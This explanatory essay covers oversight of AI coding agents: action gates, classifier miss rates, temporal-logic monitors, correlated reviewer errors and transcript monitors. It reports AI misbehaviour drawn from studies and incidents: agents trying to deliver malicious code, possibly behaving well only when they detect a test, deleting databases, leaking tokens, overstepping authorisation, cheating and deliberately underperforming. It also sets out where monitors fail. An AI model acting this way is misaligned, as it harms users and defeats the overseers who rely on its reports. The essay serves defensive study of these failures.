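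Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay that included all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays. But if they stopped and asked it directly after it had seen enough clarifications, it usually acknowledged that the attack would harm a real person. Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed some gap between their answers and their behaviour. A developer who gives an agent more freedom because it says the right things about what it would do is therefore relying on poor evidence.

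In a broader test, the researchers gave eight models simulated security challenges in 100 scenarios. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and looked at the reasons the models gave when they did not.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
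| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

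Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 runs. Taken at face value, the 3/*n* bound puts its failure rate on such tasks under about 1%, though the runs are not fully independent because each scenario was run three times. But the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently at work, like the saboteur who recognises the spot checks.

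XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, while UK AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. Both explanations could be true, and these results don't distinguish between them. When UK AISI tested whether two other Claude models would sabotage safety research, neither did so spontaneously, but it again could not rule out that they knew they were being tested.

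An agent may also have a clean record because it can't yet do the harmful thing, in which case the record is weak evidence of what it will do once it can. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but when it held back it mostly cited practical obstacles. Its more capable successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, tried in 7% and 32% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret, however, because in 89% of its runs it correctly described its tool results as fabricated.

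All these tests involved security challenges, and the incident replays started in the middle of an attack, so they don't give a failure rate for an agent that repairs payment software. But they weaken the case for promoting such an agent because it passed a test it could recognise as a test. The shop would do better to base promotions on real jobs, checked after the agent finishes, with no sign beforehand of which ones the developer will examine closely.

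### Evidence or habit?

Most people who give agents more freedom have no written rules for it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how they do it in Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

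Anthropic sees a gradual build-up of trust and a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they can refuse a bad one and seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and interrupt when something goes wrong. This is close to what supporters of staged trust recommend, and the extra interruptions are a sign that at least some experienced users were still watching.

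The figures don't show that users' trust in the agent was justified, though. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, and Anthropic acknowledges that some users may simply have got round to changing that setting. The experienced users were also unusual. The study covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Users who got poor results had probably given up long before reaching 750 sessions. People also interrupt the agent for many reasons. In 32% of cases they were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

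Anthropic's study doesn't compare each user's level of trust with the number of faults in the agent's earlier work for that user, so it can't show whether users trust the agent because of evidence or habit. The nearest thing to that comparison is data from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent's success rate and freedom increased together, although the models and the tasks may have changed as well.

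Other findings look more like habit. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, and the growth continued smoothly as new models came out. Anthropic takes this to mean that better models were not the only cause. The smooth growth also suggests that users did not put each new model on probation. In a separate sample of agents that other companies had built on Claude, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. A developer following the promotion rules would aim for more involvement on complex tasks than on simple ones, though Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

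Now that auto mode is the default on most plans, many new users start without step-by-step approval. They have no experience with the agent yet, so any trust they have in it rests on Anthropic's testing and safeguards.

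## The case for checking some actions before they take effect

The main safeguard in auto mode is an action gate, which holds an action back until it passes a check. Gates are useful because a later check cannot repair some kinds of harm. If the shop's agent posts the payment system's password on a public website, the developer can change the password on Friday, but by then strangers have had days to use it. Money sent to the wrong account may never come back. If the agent deletes the only backup, even a complete record of the deletion will not restore the data.

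Agents have made mistakes of this kind. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) cites a report that a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an agent that misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment suggesting that letting an agent undo its actions can do little to prevent harm. In each of the 682 tasks, the obvious way to meet a reasonable request does harm, such as leaking a credential or deleting data. Without any gate, the agent did the harm in 19.7% of tasks. With a system that ran each command, showed the agent what had changed and let it undo the change, the figure was 21.2%, partly because nobody can recall a credential once the agent has sent it.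 The researchers' own gate, which checked each command before it ran, cut the figure to 6.7%. Timing was not the only difference between the two systems, since the undo system left the decision to the agent that had made the mistake.

### Which actions should wait

The developer can sort actions by whether the shop can undo them, how far their effects reach, and how fast the harm grows. Anthropic combined the first two in a scale it used to grade harm in real sessions. A reversible change to the user's own workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10. Speed also matters when the check comes late, because the harm can keep growing until then.

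A workable rule has four parts:

- If nobody can undo the action, check it first, unless the worst result is trivial.
- If undoing it would need the cooperation of people outside the shop, check it first when the stakes are more than the shop can afford to lose.
- If the shop can undo it but the agent can repeat it quickly, limit the number or total value allowed between checks.
- Let everything else go ahead and check it later.

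| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Whom does it affect? | How fast does harm grow? | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a copy of the payment code | Yes | Nobody yet | It doesn't | Later |
| Installing new payment code | The code, but not the sales it has handled | Every customer | With each sale | First, until the agent has earned more freedom |
| Refunding £20 | Partly | One customer | Slowly, unless there are hundreds | Later, up to a daily limit |
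| Sending the customer list to an outside address | No | Every customer | At once | First, or never allow it |
| Deleting the last backup | No | The whole shop | Not at all until someone needs it | First |

Deleting a backup may cause no trouble for months, so someone who sorted actions only by how fast they do harm would let the deletion go ahead without checking it first.

### Nine hundred actions in half an hour

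If the agent takes 30 actions a minute and a review begins after 30 minutes, the agent has already taken 900 actions. It could have taken many more under OpenAI's target, which allows 30 minutes from the end of a run. If one action in 100 is a mistaken £20 refund, the shop has lost £180 and can try to get it back. But if one of the 900 actions sends out the customer list, the review can only confirm the leak. Starting the review after five minutes would reduce the count to 150 actions, but the leak might be among them.

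Checking all 900 actions first would be slow. The gate that Wu and colleagues built took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide on a command, so 900 decisions would add 48 minutes to half an hour of work. But few actions need the check. In its February study of agents that other companies had built on Claude, Anthropic found that about 0.8% of actions were irreversible. At that rate, a gate that checked only irreversible actions would hold up about seven of the 900, for 23 seconds in all. The share would probably be higher for a shop whose agent sends refunds, and the system would still need a way to identify which actions are irreversible.

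Almost all of the delay in checking an action before it takes effect comes from deciding whether to allow it. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) measured a software gate for actions such as taking payments and found that an action took about 53 millionths of a second to pass through it.

### Asking a person

The simplest check is human approval. The agent shows a person the command it is about to run and waits for them to accept or refuse it. The person may know things that aren't in any file, for example that the backup labelled "old" is the only one that works.

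The weakness of asking people to approve actions is approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop reading them. By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of requests, up from 93%. Most requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed and only 3% of its requests for single actions. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

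### Asking a classifier

Auto mode gives most of these decisions to a classifier, here an AI model that decides whether to allow an action. As Anthropic described it in March, the gate works as follows:

1. The agent can read and search files without a check, because this changes nothing.
2. It can also edit files inside the project without a check, because the user can review the edits later in the project's history.
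3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage objects, the classifier reasons about the action at more length and makes the final decision.

The fast stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the real overreaching actions in Anthropic's test set. Adding the longer reasoning cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, a trade-off Anthropic accepted in order to have far fewer interruptions.

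The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. An agent therefore can't get an action approved by arguing for it, and instructions that an attacker planted in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier also lacks facts it may need. If the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or guessed it.

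When the gate blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. The classifier should never approve some types of action, such as sending secrets to an outside address, even at the user's request. The gate has stopped serious mistakes inside Anthropic. In one long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips.

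OpenAI's version relies more on the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a gate in Codex where a separate agent reviews only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. The agent approves about 99% of them, and sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval. According to OpenAI's guide to the feature, *Auto-review*, the agent should block, among other things, sending secrets to untrusted destinations and destructive actions that risk irreversible damage. It doesn't review routine actions inside the sandbox, so the user has to keep anything irreplaceable out of the sandbox.

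### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison between people and its classifier. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage.

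The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed only six that a tester had blocked. People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default, and the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had no code of their own to lose. A developer whose shop depends on a database would presumably look harder at a command to delete it. The gap is so large that the experiment is still good evidence against relying on people to click through requests. It's weaker evidence about careful review, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

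Data from real sessions is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and the figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of using either mode.

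Anthropic also commissioned a test of planted instructions, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The result is reassuring about the whole system but is little evidence of how well the gate works, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks off. Willison, who has long warned about such attacks, wants more independent confirmation.

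### Miss rates from 11% to 81%

The only independent test of auto mode's accuracy in this group of studies had a much worse result. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also held other people's jobs with similar names. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode let 115 of those 142 through.

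| Test | What the gate had to stop | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Anthropic, March | Real overreaching actions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | Actions on targets the user had not authorised | 81% of 142 | 20% of 111 |
| Ji and colleagues, only actions the classifier checked | The same | 70% of 91 | 32% of 69 |

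These figures are consistent, as Ji and colleagues point out. A command to wipe a live database is alarming in almost any session, but cancelling a job is ordinary, and whether it is wrong depends on whose job it is. The agent may learn that from a tool result that the classifier never receives. Anthropic found the same weakness in its test. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Ji and colleagues designed a test around that kind of mistake.

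Coverage also explains some of the difference. The agent made 93 of the 253 changes by editing project files, which auto mode allows without a check, so all 51 unauthorised edits among them went through. The test probably exaggerates this problem for ordinary programming, because its project files controlled jobs and stored objects, and the agent often edited them when it couldn't find the usual command. But the shop has the same gap if it keeps its refund limits in a project file.

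Anthropic's 17% miss rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. A true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30% would fit the result. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues tested an earlier version of the gate in April. Anthropic has since strengthened it with help from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, and the miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

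More explicit instructions made no clear difference in the test. The gate missed 94% of unauthorised actions in tasks that named a single target and 78% in those with the broadest wording, although the mix of tasks accounts for part of this gap. The shop should therefore enforce its most important limits in ways that need no judgement. For example, the payment service itself could refuse any refund above £50, so the limit would hold even if a classifier was wrong about what the developer had authorised.

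### Looking at what a command does

Better evidence can also improve a gate's decisions. Wu and colleagues ran each command in a sandbox with a snapshot and no network access, recorded its effects, and only then asked an AI model whether the effects fitted the user's request. If the answer was no, the system restored the snapshot.

In one task, the user asked for a routine database update, but the update command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it because the user had asked for exactly that command. The new gate recorded the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes and blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the safe part.

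The researchers also put their gate inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier, with the same agent and the same approving model. Harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the 682 tasks, and from 62.7% to 6.9% on 102 tasks that hid the harm inside a tool. The gate blocked only 2% of harmless versions of those tasks. (Both gates used an OpenAI model to make the decisions, so the comparison doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it.)

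This method suits database updates better than refunds. The sandbox can record that the agent tried to contact the bank, but it can't reverse a real payment once it has gone through. A program could also behave well during the sandbox run and cause damage later, and the benchmarks didn't include an attacker who tried that.

### Intervening before a predicted violation

Some rules concern the order of events, so a gate that considers one action at a time can't enforce them. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, built monitors that follow such rules through a run and intervene when they predict a violation. They write the rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences. A rule for the shop might be

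(¬refund) U confirmed,

which means "no refund until the agent has confirmed the double charge".

After each step, a labelling program or AI model identifies which of the relevant events have happened. The monitor then rewrites the rule as whatever still has to be satisfied. Once the agent confirms the charge, nothing remains of this one. To look ahead, the monitor generates several possible continuations of the run and calculates

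estimated risk = continuations that break the rule ÷ continuations generated.

If the agent sends a refund too early in four of ten continuations, the estimated risk is 0.4. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor would intervene before the agent's next step. It could remind the agent of the rule, generate several alternative actions and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations, or give the step to a copy of the model whose only instruction is to obey the rules.

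The researchers tested this in three simulated settings: delivering packages by truck, cooking a meal and doing school science experiments. The monitor looked three steps ahead, and they ran each method 40 times in each setting. For every combination of model and setting, at least one type of intervention reduced violations, and the agents did their tasks about as well as before. A user would still have to find out which type works for a particular agent.

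A cooking game is very different from a live payment system. The predictions assume no new information arrives during the next few steps, so they would miss a violation caused by a web page the agent has yet to read. Lowering the threshold prevents more violations but interrupts more harmless work. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes a faster monitor with the same tradeoff. The monitor looks up the risk in a table in under a thousandth of a millisecond, and can block the action, warn the agent or wait for a person.

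### The reply from those who prefer later review

People who would rather review the record afterwards object that gates slow the work down. They are clearly right about human approval at night. If the agent asks a question at one in the morning and the developer arrives at eight, the shop loses seven hours. Automatic gates cause much less delay, but they can still end a run. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode asks a person to take over, or stops if it has no way to ask. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce 20 blocks in about 5,000 checked actions. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more code changes, but that may be because the busiest programmers adopted it first.

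They also argue that gates lead people to approve requests out of habit, and the experiment with 1,053 testers supports this. Asking less often would help, but probably not enough, since people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The form of the request may matter more. Users pushed back on plans far more often than on single commands, so the developer might do better to ask one question, such as "Refund 80 customers a total of £4,000?", than to send 80 separate requests.

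The hardest objection to answer is that a gate checks each step in isolation. If the agent sends 80 refunds of £45 to the same account, each one is under the limit and looks ordinary, but anyone reading the full list would spot the pattern at once. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (2026) makes the related point that a gate's decision is about an action, not the intent behind it.

Monitors like those of Alamdari and colleagues partly address this because they keep track of earlier steps. They also did better than AI models that read the whole log for violations. In a separate test, smaller models began to fail when two related events were about ten steps apart. Leading models, none newer than 2025, also got worse when the rules were complicated. But the monitors check only for violations of rules that somebody has written. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists detecting gradual drift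 across a run, early enough to contain it, as an unsolved problem.

The shop could add a daily cap of £500 and a limit of one refund per account, which would stop the 80 payments after the first. These limits would not stop the agent from refunding ten different customers who had not been charged twice. The developer would still have to compare the refunds with the bank's list to find those.

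## How often does a second checker catch what the first missed?

The refund caps, the gate and the comparison with the bank's list each give the shop another chance to stop a wrong refund. These extra chances help more if the precautions fail on different refunds.

People who combine several precautions are betting that their checks miss different cases. If so, a few low-effort checks that each miss a good deal can together miss very little. If the checks tend to fail on the same cases, a second one adds little, and the developer would do better to spend the time it would take on improving a single check or reducing what the agent can reach.

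### What shared mistakes cost

Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of the faults in the agent's code, and the developer adds a second reviewer that also misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of the faults get past both (0.1 × 0.1). But some faults are harder to spot than others, so reviewers' errors are often correlated, meaning that they tend to miss the same faults. The correlation ρ is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same faults.

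Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the overlap. If the reviewers' miss rates are *m*₁ and *m*₂, the share of faults that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

With two miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.25, this gives

0.01 + 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0325,

or 3.25%, more than three times the figure for independent reviewers. The added reviewer catches 67.5% of what the original one missed, instead of 90%.

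A second reviewer is still worth having, but further reviewers of the same kind add much less. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model from reliability engineering in which checkers that share a component, such as an underlying AI model, all miss certain faults, and each has an independent chance of missing any other fault. For these reviewers, the model implies that 2.7% of faults get through no matter how many reviewers there are. The total share that gets through falls from 10% with one reviewer to 3.25% with two and 2.74% with three.

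### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Doubts about independent checking go back to an experiment on human programmers. Engineers had proposed making critical software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions, and taking the majority answer. This method can greatly improve reliability only if the versions fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that used radar readings to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and then all 27 ran on a million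 random inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, while independent failures at their individual rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed on each of two inputs.

Programs from both universities shared failures, so the students' university didn't explain the overlap. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If testing does have that effect, the faults left in an agent's code after it passes its tests may be the ones the next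 checker is most likely to miss.

Some supporters of the method criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work. The result has since held up when the programmers were AI systems.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to coding agents, using five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed all 200 tests. When these programs were run on a million inputs, 27 never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, although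 a smaller circle sometimes contains them.

Changing the harness helped only a little. When two programs both failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same harness and 55% of pairs from different harnesses.

Ron and colleagues still found majority voting useful. Across all possible groups of three programs, the average was 131 failures per million inputs, compared with 387 for a single program. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for 218 of the 387. Voting eliminated the unusual mistakes but had almost no effect on the common one. The worst group failed 419 times, far fewer than the worst program but barely fewer than the 429 failures of a single program at the 95th percentile.

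Voting also helped less than hoped in a broader test. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected solutions to 224 programming-contest problems from 12 models. Voting among five solutions raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions came from the same model, voting gave less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of the instructions.

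The shop could have three agents write the fix for double charges, then compare the results. But if the developer's instructions don't mention late replies from the bank, all three might overlook that case, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

### Different companies, similar errors

An AI reviewer from another company can offer a fresh view, but it may also share some of the first model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared different models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

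Kim and colleagues found that, after they controlled for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed only about two to seven percentage points more often. More accurate models were also more likely to choose the same wrong answer, even when they came from different companies. If that trend has continued, today's models may share more wrong answers than the older ones in the study. But the 60% cannot be used as the correlation in the formula for two reviewers, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. Models may also agree because a question has one especially plausible wrong answer.

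Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models accept the same false claim, which is closer to what a reviewer does. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five collections of claims. They used both the models' written answers and probes, which are simple classifiers that extract a verdict from a model's internal activity.

With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type of probe, the rate of shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. With either type, the second model disagreed with only about two-fifths of the better model's mistakes.

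A lower correlation helps so little because the models' accuracy also matters. Suppose the shop's reviewer misses 10% of faults. The developer can add a model from the same family that also misses 10%, or one from another family that misses 20%. The same-family pair, with a correlation of 0.36, misses 4.2% of faults, while the mixed pair, with a correlation of 0.26, misses 5.1%. The more accurate model is the better choice here, even though its mistakes are more strongly correlated with the original reviewer's.

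The experiment used fixed sentences, and the models could not reason before answering, so mistakes may overlap less among agents that can run code or look things up. Still, a panel of models may be less varied than its size suggests. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much independent information as two.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe an easy way to expose some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. The user asks each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the collection. In most of the remaining cases,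 at least one model had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its answers did not contradict each other. The shop's developer could ask one session whether a refund was due and another whether it was not due, and look into any refund where both say yes.

### The same conversation, a fresh session or another model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared three ways of reviewing 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6. The pieces were code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The reviewer was Claude in the conversation that had produced the work, Claude in a fresh session that contained only the finished work, or a model from OpenAI or Google.

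Claude found 28% of the errors when it reviewed its work once in the same conversation and 27% when it did so in a fresh session. The fresh session raised somewhat fewer false alarms, but its overall score was not statistically significantly better. A second review in the same conversation gave worse results. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, given the same material as the fresh session, found 40% of the errors but raised more false alarms, and its overall score was not significantly better either.

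The differences were larger when Song combined two reviews. In one set of runs, a fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 errors. Of the 94 it missed, another fresh Claude session caught 8 (9%), while GPT-5.4 caught 29 (31%). On this evidence, a different model is a much better second reviewer than the same model. But GPT-5.4 caught 35 of the 56 errors that Claude had found (63%), so it was about half as likely to catch an error that Claude had missed.

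This comparison came from one of the most favourable sets of runs. Across all the runs, a Claude review paired with a GPT-5.4 review found 45% to 57% of the errors, and two Claude reviews found 30% to 43%. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, nearly as many as the 82 found by the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have helped mainly because it was a better reviewer. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and nobody checked its accuracy by hand.

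The overlap could also mislead someone who wants to know how many errors remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish appear in a later catch. The same method applied to two independent reviewers gives

total errors ≈ errors A found × errors B found ÷ errors both found.

For Claude and GPT-5.4, the estimate is 56 × 64 ÷ 35, or about 102 errors in total. They had found 85 different errors between them, so a developer using this method would expect about 17 more, but there were 65. The estimate was far too low because both reviewers tended to find the easy errors and miss the hard ones.

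### Errors planted in scientific papers

Checkers that work in different ways may overlap less in the errors they catch. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They gave the papers to 12 AI review systems, including their own, Skepthical.

The share of errors found depended heavily on the reviewer and its instructions. Given a one-sentence request for a review, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Detailed instructions raised Claude Code's share from 29% to 61%. Users should probably make sure their existing reviewer has good instructions before adding a second one.

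When given the detailed instructions, Claude Code wrote small programs to check the papers' numbers. Skepthical also ran code, and its design required it to open the cited papers. Claude Code could have retrieved those too but never did. On numerical and citation errors in astrophysics, the correlation between what the two systems caught was only about 0.04, although both used Claude Opus 4.7 for at least part of the work. There were only 45 errors of each type, so the true correlation could be noticeably higher.

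Independence was much more useful for numerical errors than for citation errors. Skepthical caught 80% of the numerical errors and Claude Code caught 91%, so if they failed independently, the pair would miss only about 2%. For citation errors, they caught 47% and 27%, so the pair would still miss about 40%. Independent failures don't help much when both checkers are bad at the task.

Older models did much worse. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two open-weight models on 55 conference papers containing 145 planted errors. The models found 12% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22% when also told to cross-check the paper's claims. Neither model caught any of the errors that reversed the direction of a trend.

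Alharbi also compared the scores that people and models gave to papers without planted errors. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 to the weakest group and 6.8 to the strongest, while the models gave every group between 7.0 and 8.1. The comparison is biased in favor of the human reviewers, because Alharbi had used their scores to sort most of the papers into groups. Neither study measured how many of the planted errors people would find.

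In the approval experiment, the 1,053 testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed. This suggests that a hurried second checker adds little, though a specialist with time to read a paper or a code change would presumably do better.

### Fifty bad runs among ten thousand

A checker's false alarms matter too, especially when real problems are rare. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) measured how often AI models that read agents' transcripts missed problems and raised false alarms. METR relied on such models in its investigation of the July incident at OpenAI. It had earlier published transcripts with human labels for misbehaviour, and Hall and Thompson repeated its test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8.

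At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best readers caught nearly all the cases in which an agent had cheated on its task and about 80% of those in which it had deliberately underperformed. Researchers had staged most of the underperformance by telling a model to do badly and then editing those instructions out of its recorded reasoning, so real cases could be easier or harder to spot.

Suppose a company has 10,000 runs, and the agent deliberately underperformed in 50 of them. A monitor with these rates flags 40 of the 50 bad runs. It also flags 5% of the 9,950 sound runs, or about 498. Of its 538 flags, 40 are right, or about one in 13. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, checking them all takes about 90 hours and still leaves ten bad runs undetected.

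The company could add a second monitor with the same rates. It could then investigate a run if either monitor flags it, which catches more bad runs, or only if both do, which reduces false alarms. The table shows the results when the monitors' mistakes are independent and when they have a correlation of 0.25 on both bad and sound runs.

| Arrangement | Bad runs flagged, out of 50 | Sound runs flagged, out of 9,950 |
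|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 40 | 498 |
| Either of two, independent | 48 | 970 |
| Either of two, correlation 0.25 | 46 | 852 |
| Both of two, independent | 32 | 25 |
| Both of two, correlation 0.25 | 34 | 143 |

In this example, the correlation makes little difference to the number of bad runs found, but it matters much more for false alarms when both monitors have to agree. Two independent monitors would leave people with 57 flags to read, more than half of them correct, while two correlated monitors would leave 177, about one in five of them correct.

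Hall and Thompson conclude that AI readers are not good enough where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The latter claim needs a qualification when misbehaviour is rare. In the example, the monitor flags 5.375% of all runs, and someone who knows its error rates can work back to the share of bad runs:

(0.05375 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.005,

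or 0.5%, which is correct. But someone who believes that the false-alarm rate is 4.5% instead of 5% would get 1.2%, more than double the true figure. People would therefore have to check a sample of the flags before anyone could rely on the estimate.

### What makes a check more independent

Two checks can differ in their evidence, their method, who supplies them and what the checker gains from approving the work. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit on its evidence, on who controls the auditor and on how many technical components the auditor shares with the audited system. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. If the shop hired an outside firm to review the agent's own summary with another company's model, the audit would still get a 0, because that is the grade they give an agent's own account as evidence.

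The studies of AI reviewers give the most support to using checkers that differ in evidence and method. Skepthical and Claude Code shared a model but overlapped very little on numerical and citation errors. Using a different supplier seems to help somewhat, but Song's results don't separate the effect of a different reviewer from that of a better one, and Gorbett and colleagues found almost no reduction in shared errors. None of these experiments varied the reviewers' incentives. Rewarding a reviewer for finished work encourages it to approve the work, and rewarding it for every fault it reports encourages false alarms.

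After an AI has reviewed the shop's code, comparing refunds with the bank's list is therefore likely to catch more of the remaining mistakes than a second AI review would. But both checks could miss the same mistake if they rely on the developer's definition of a double charge. If that definition wrongly counts buying a second coffee as a double charge, both would approve the refund.

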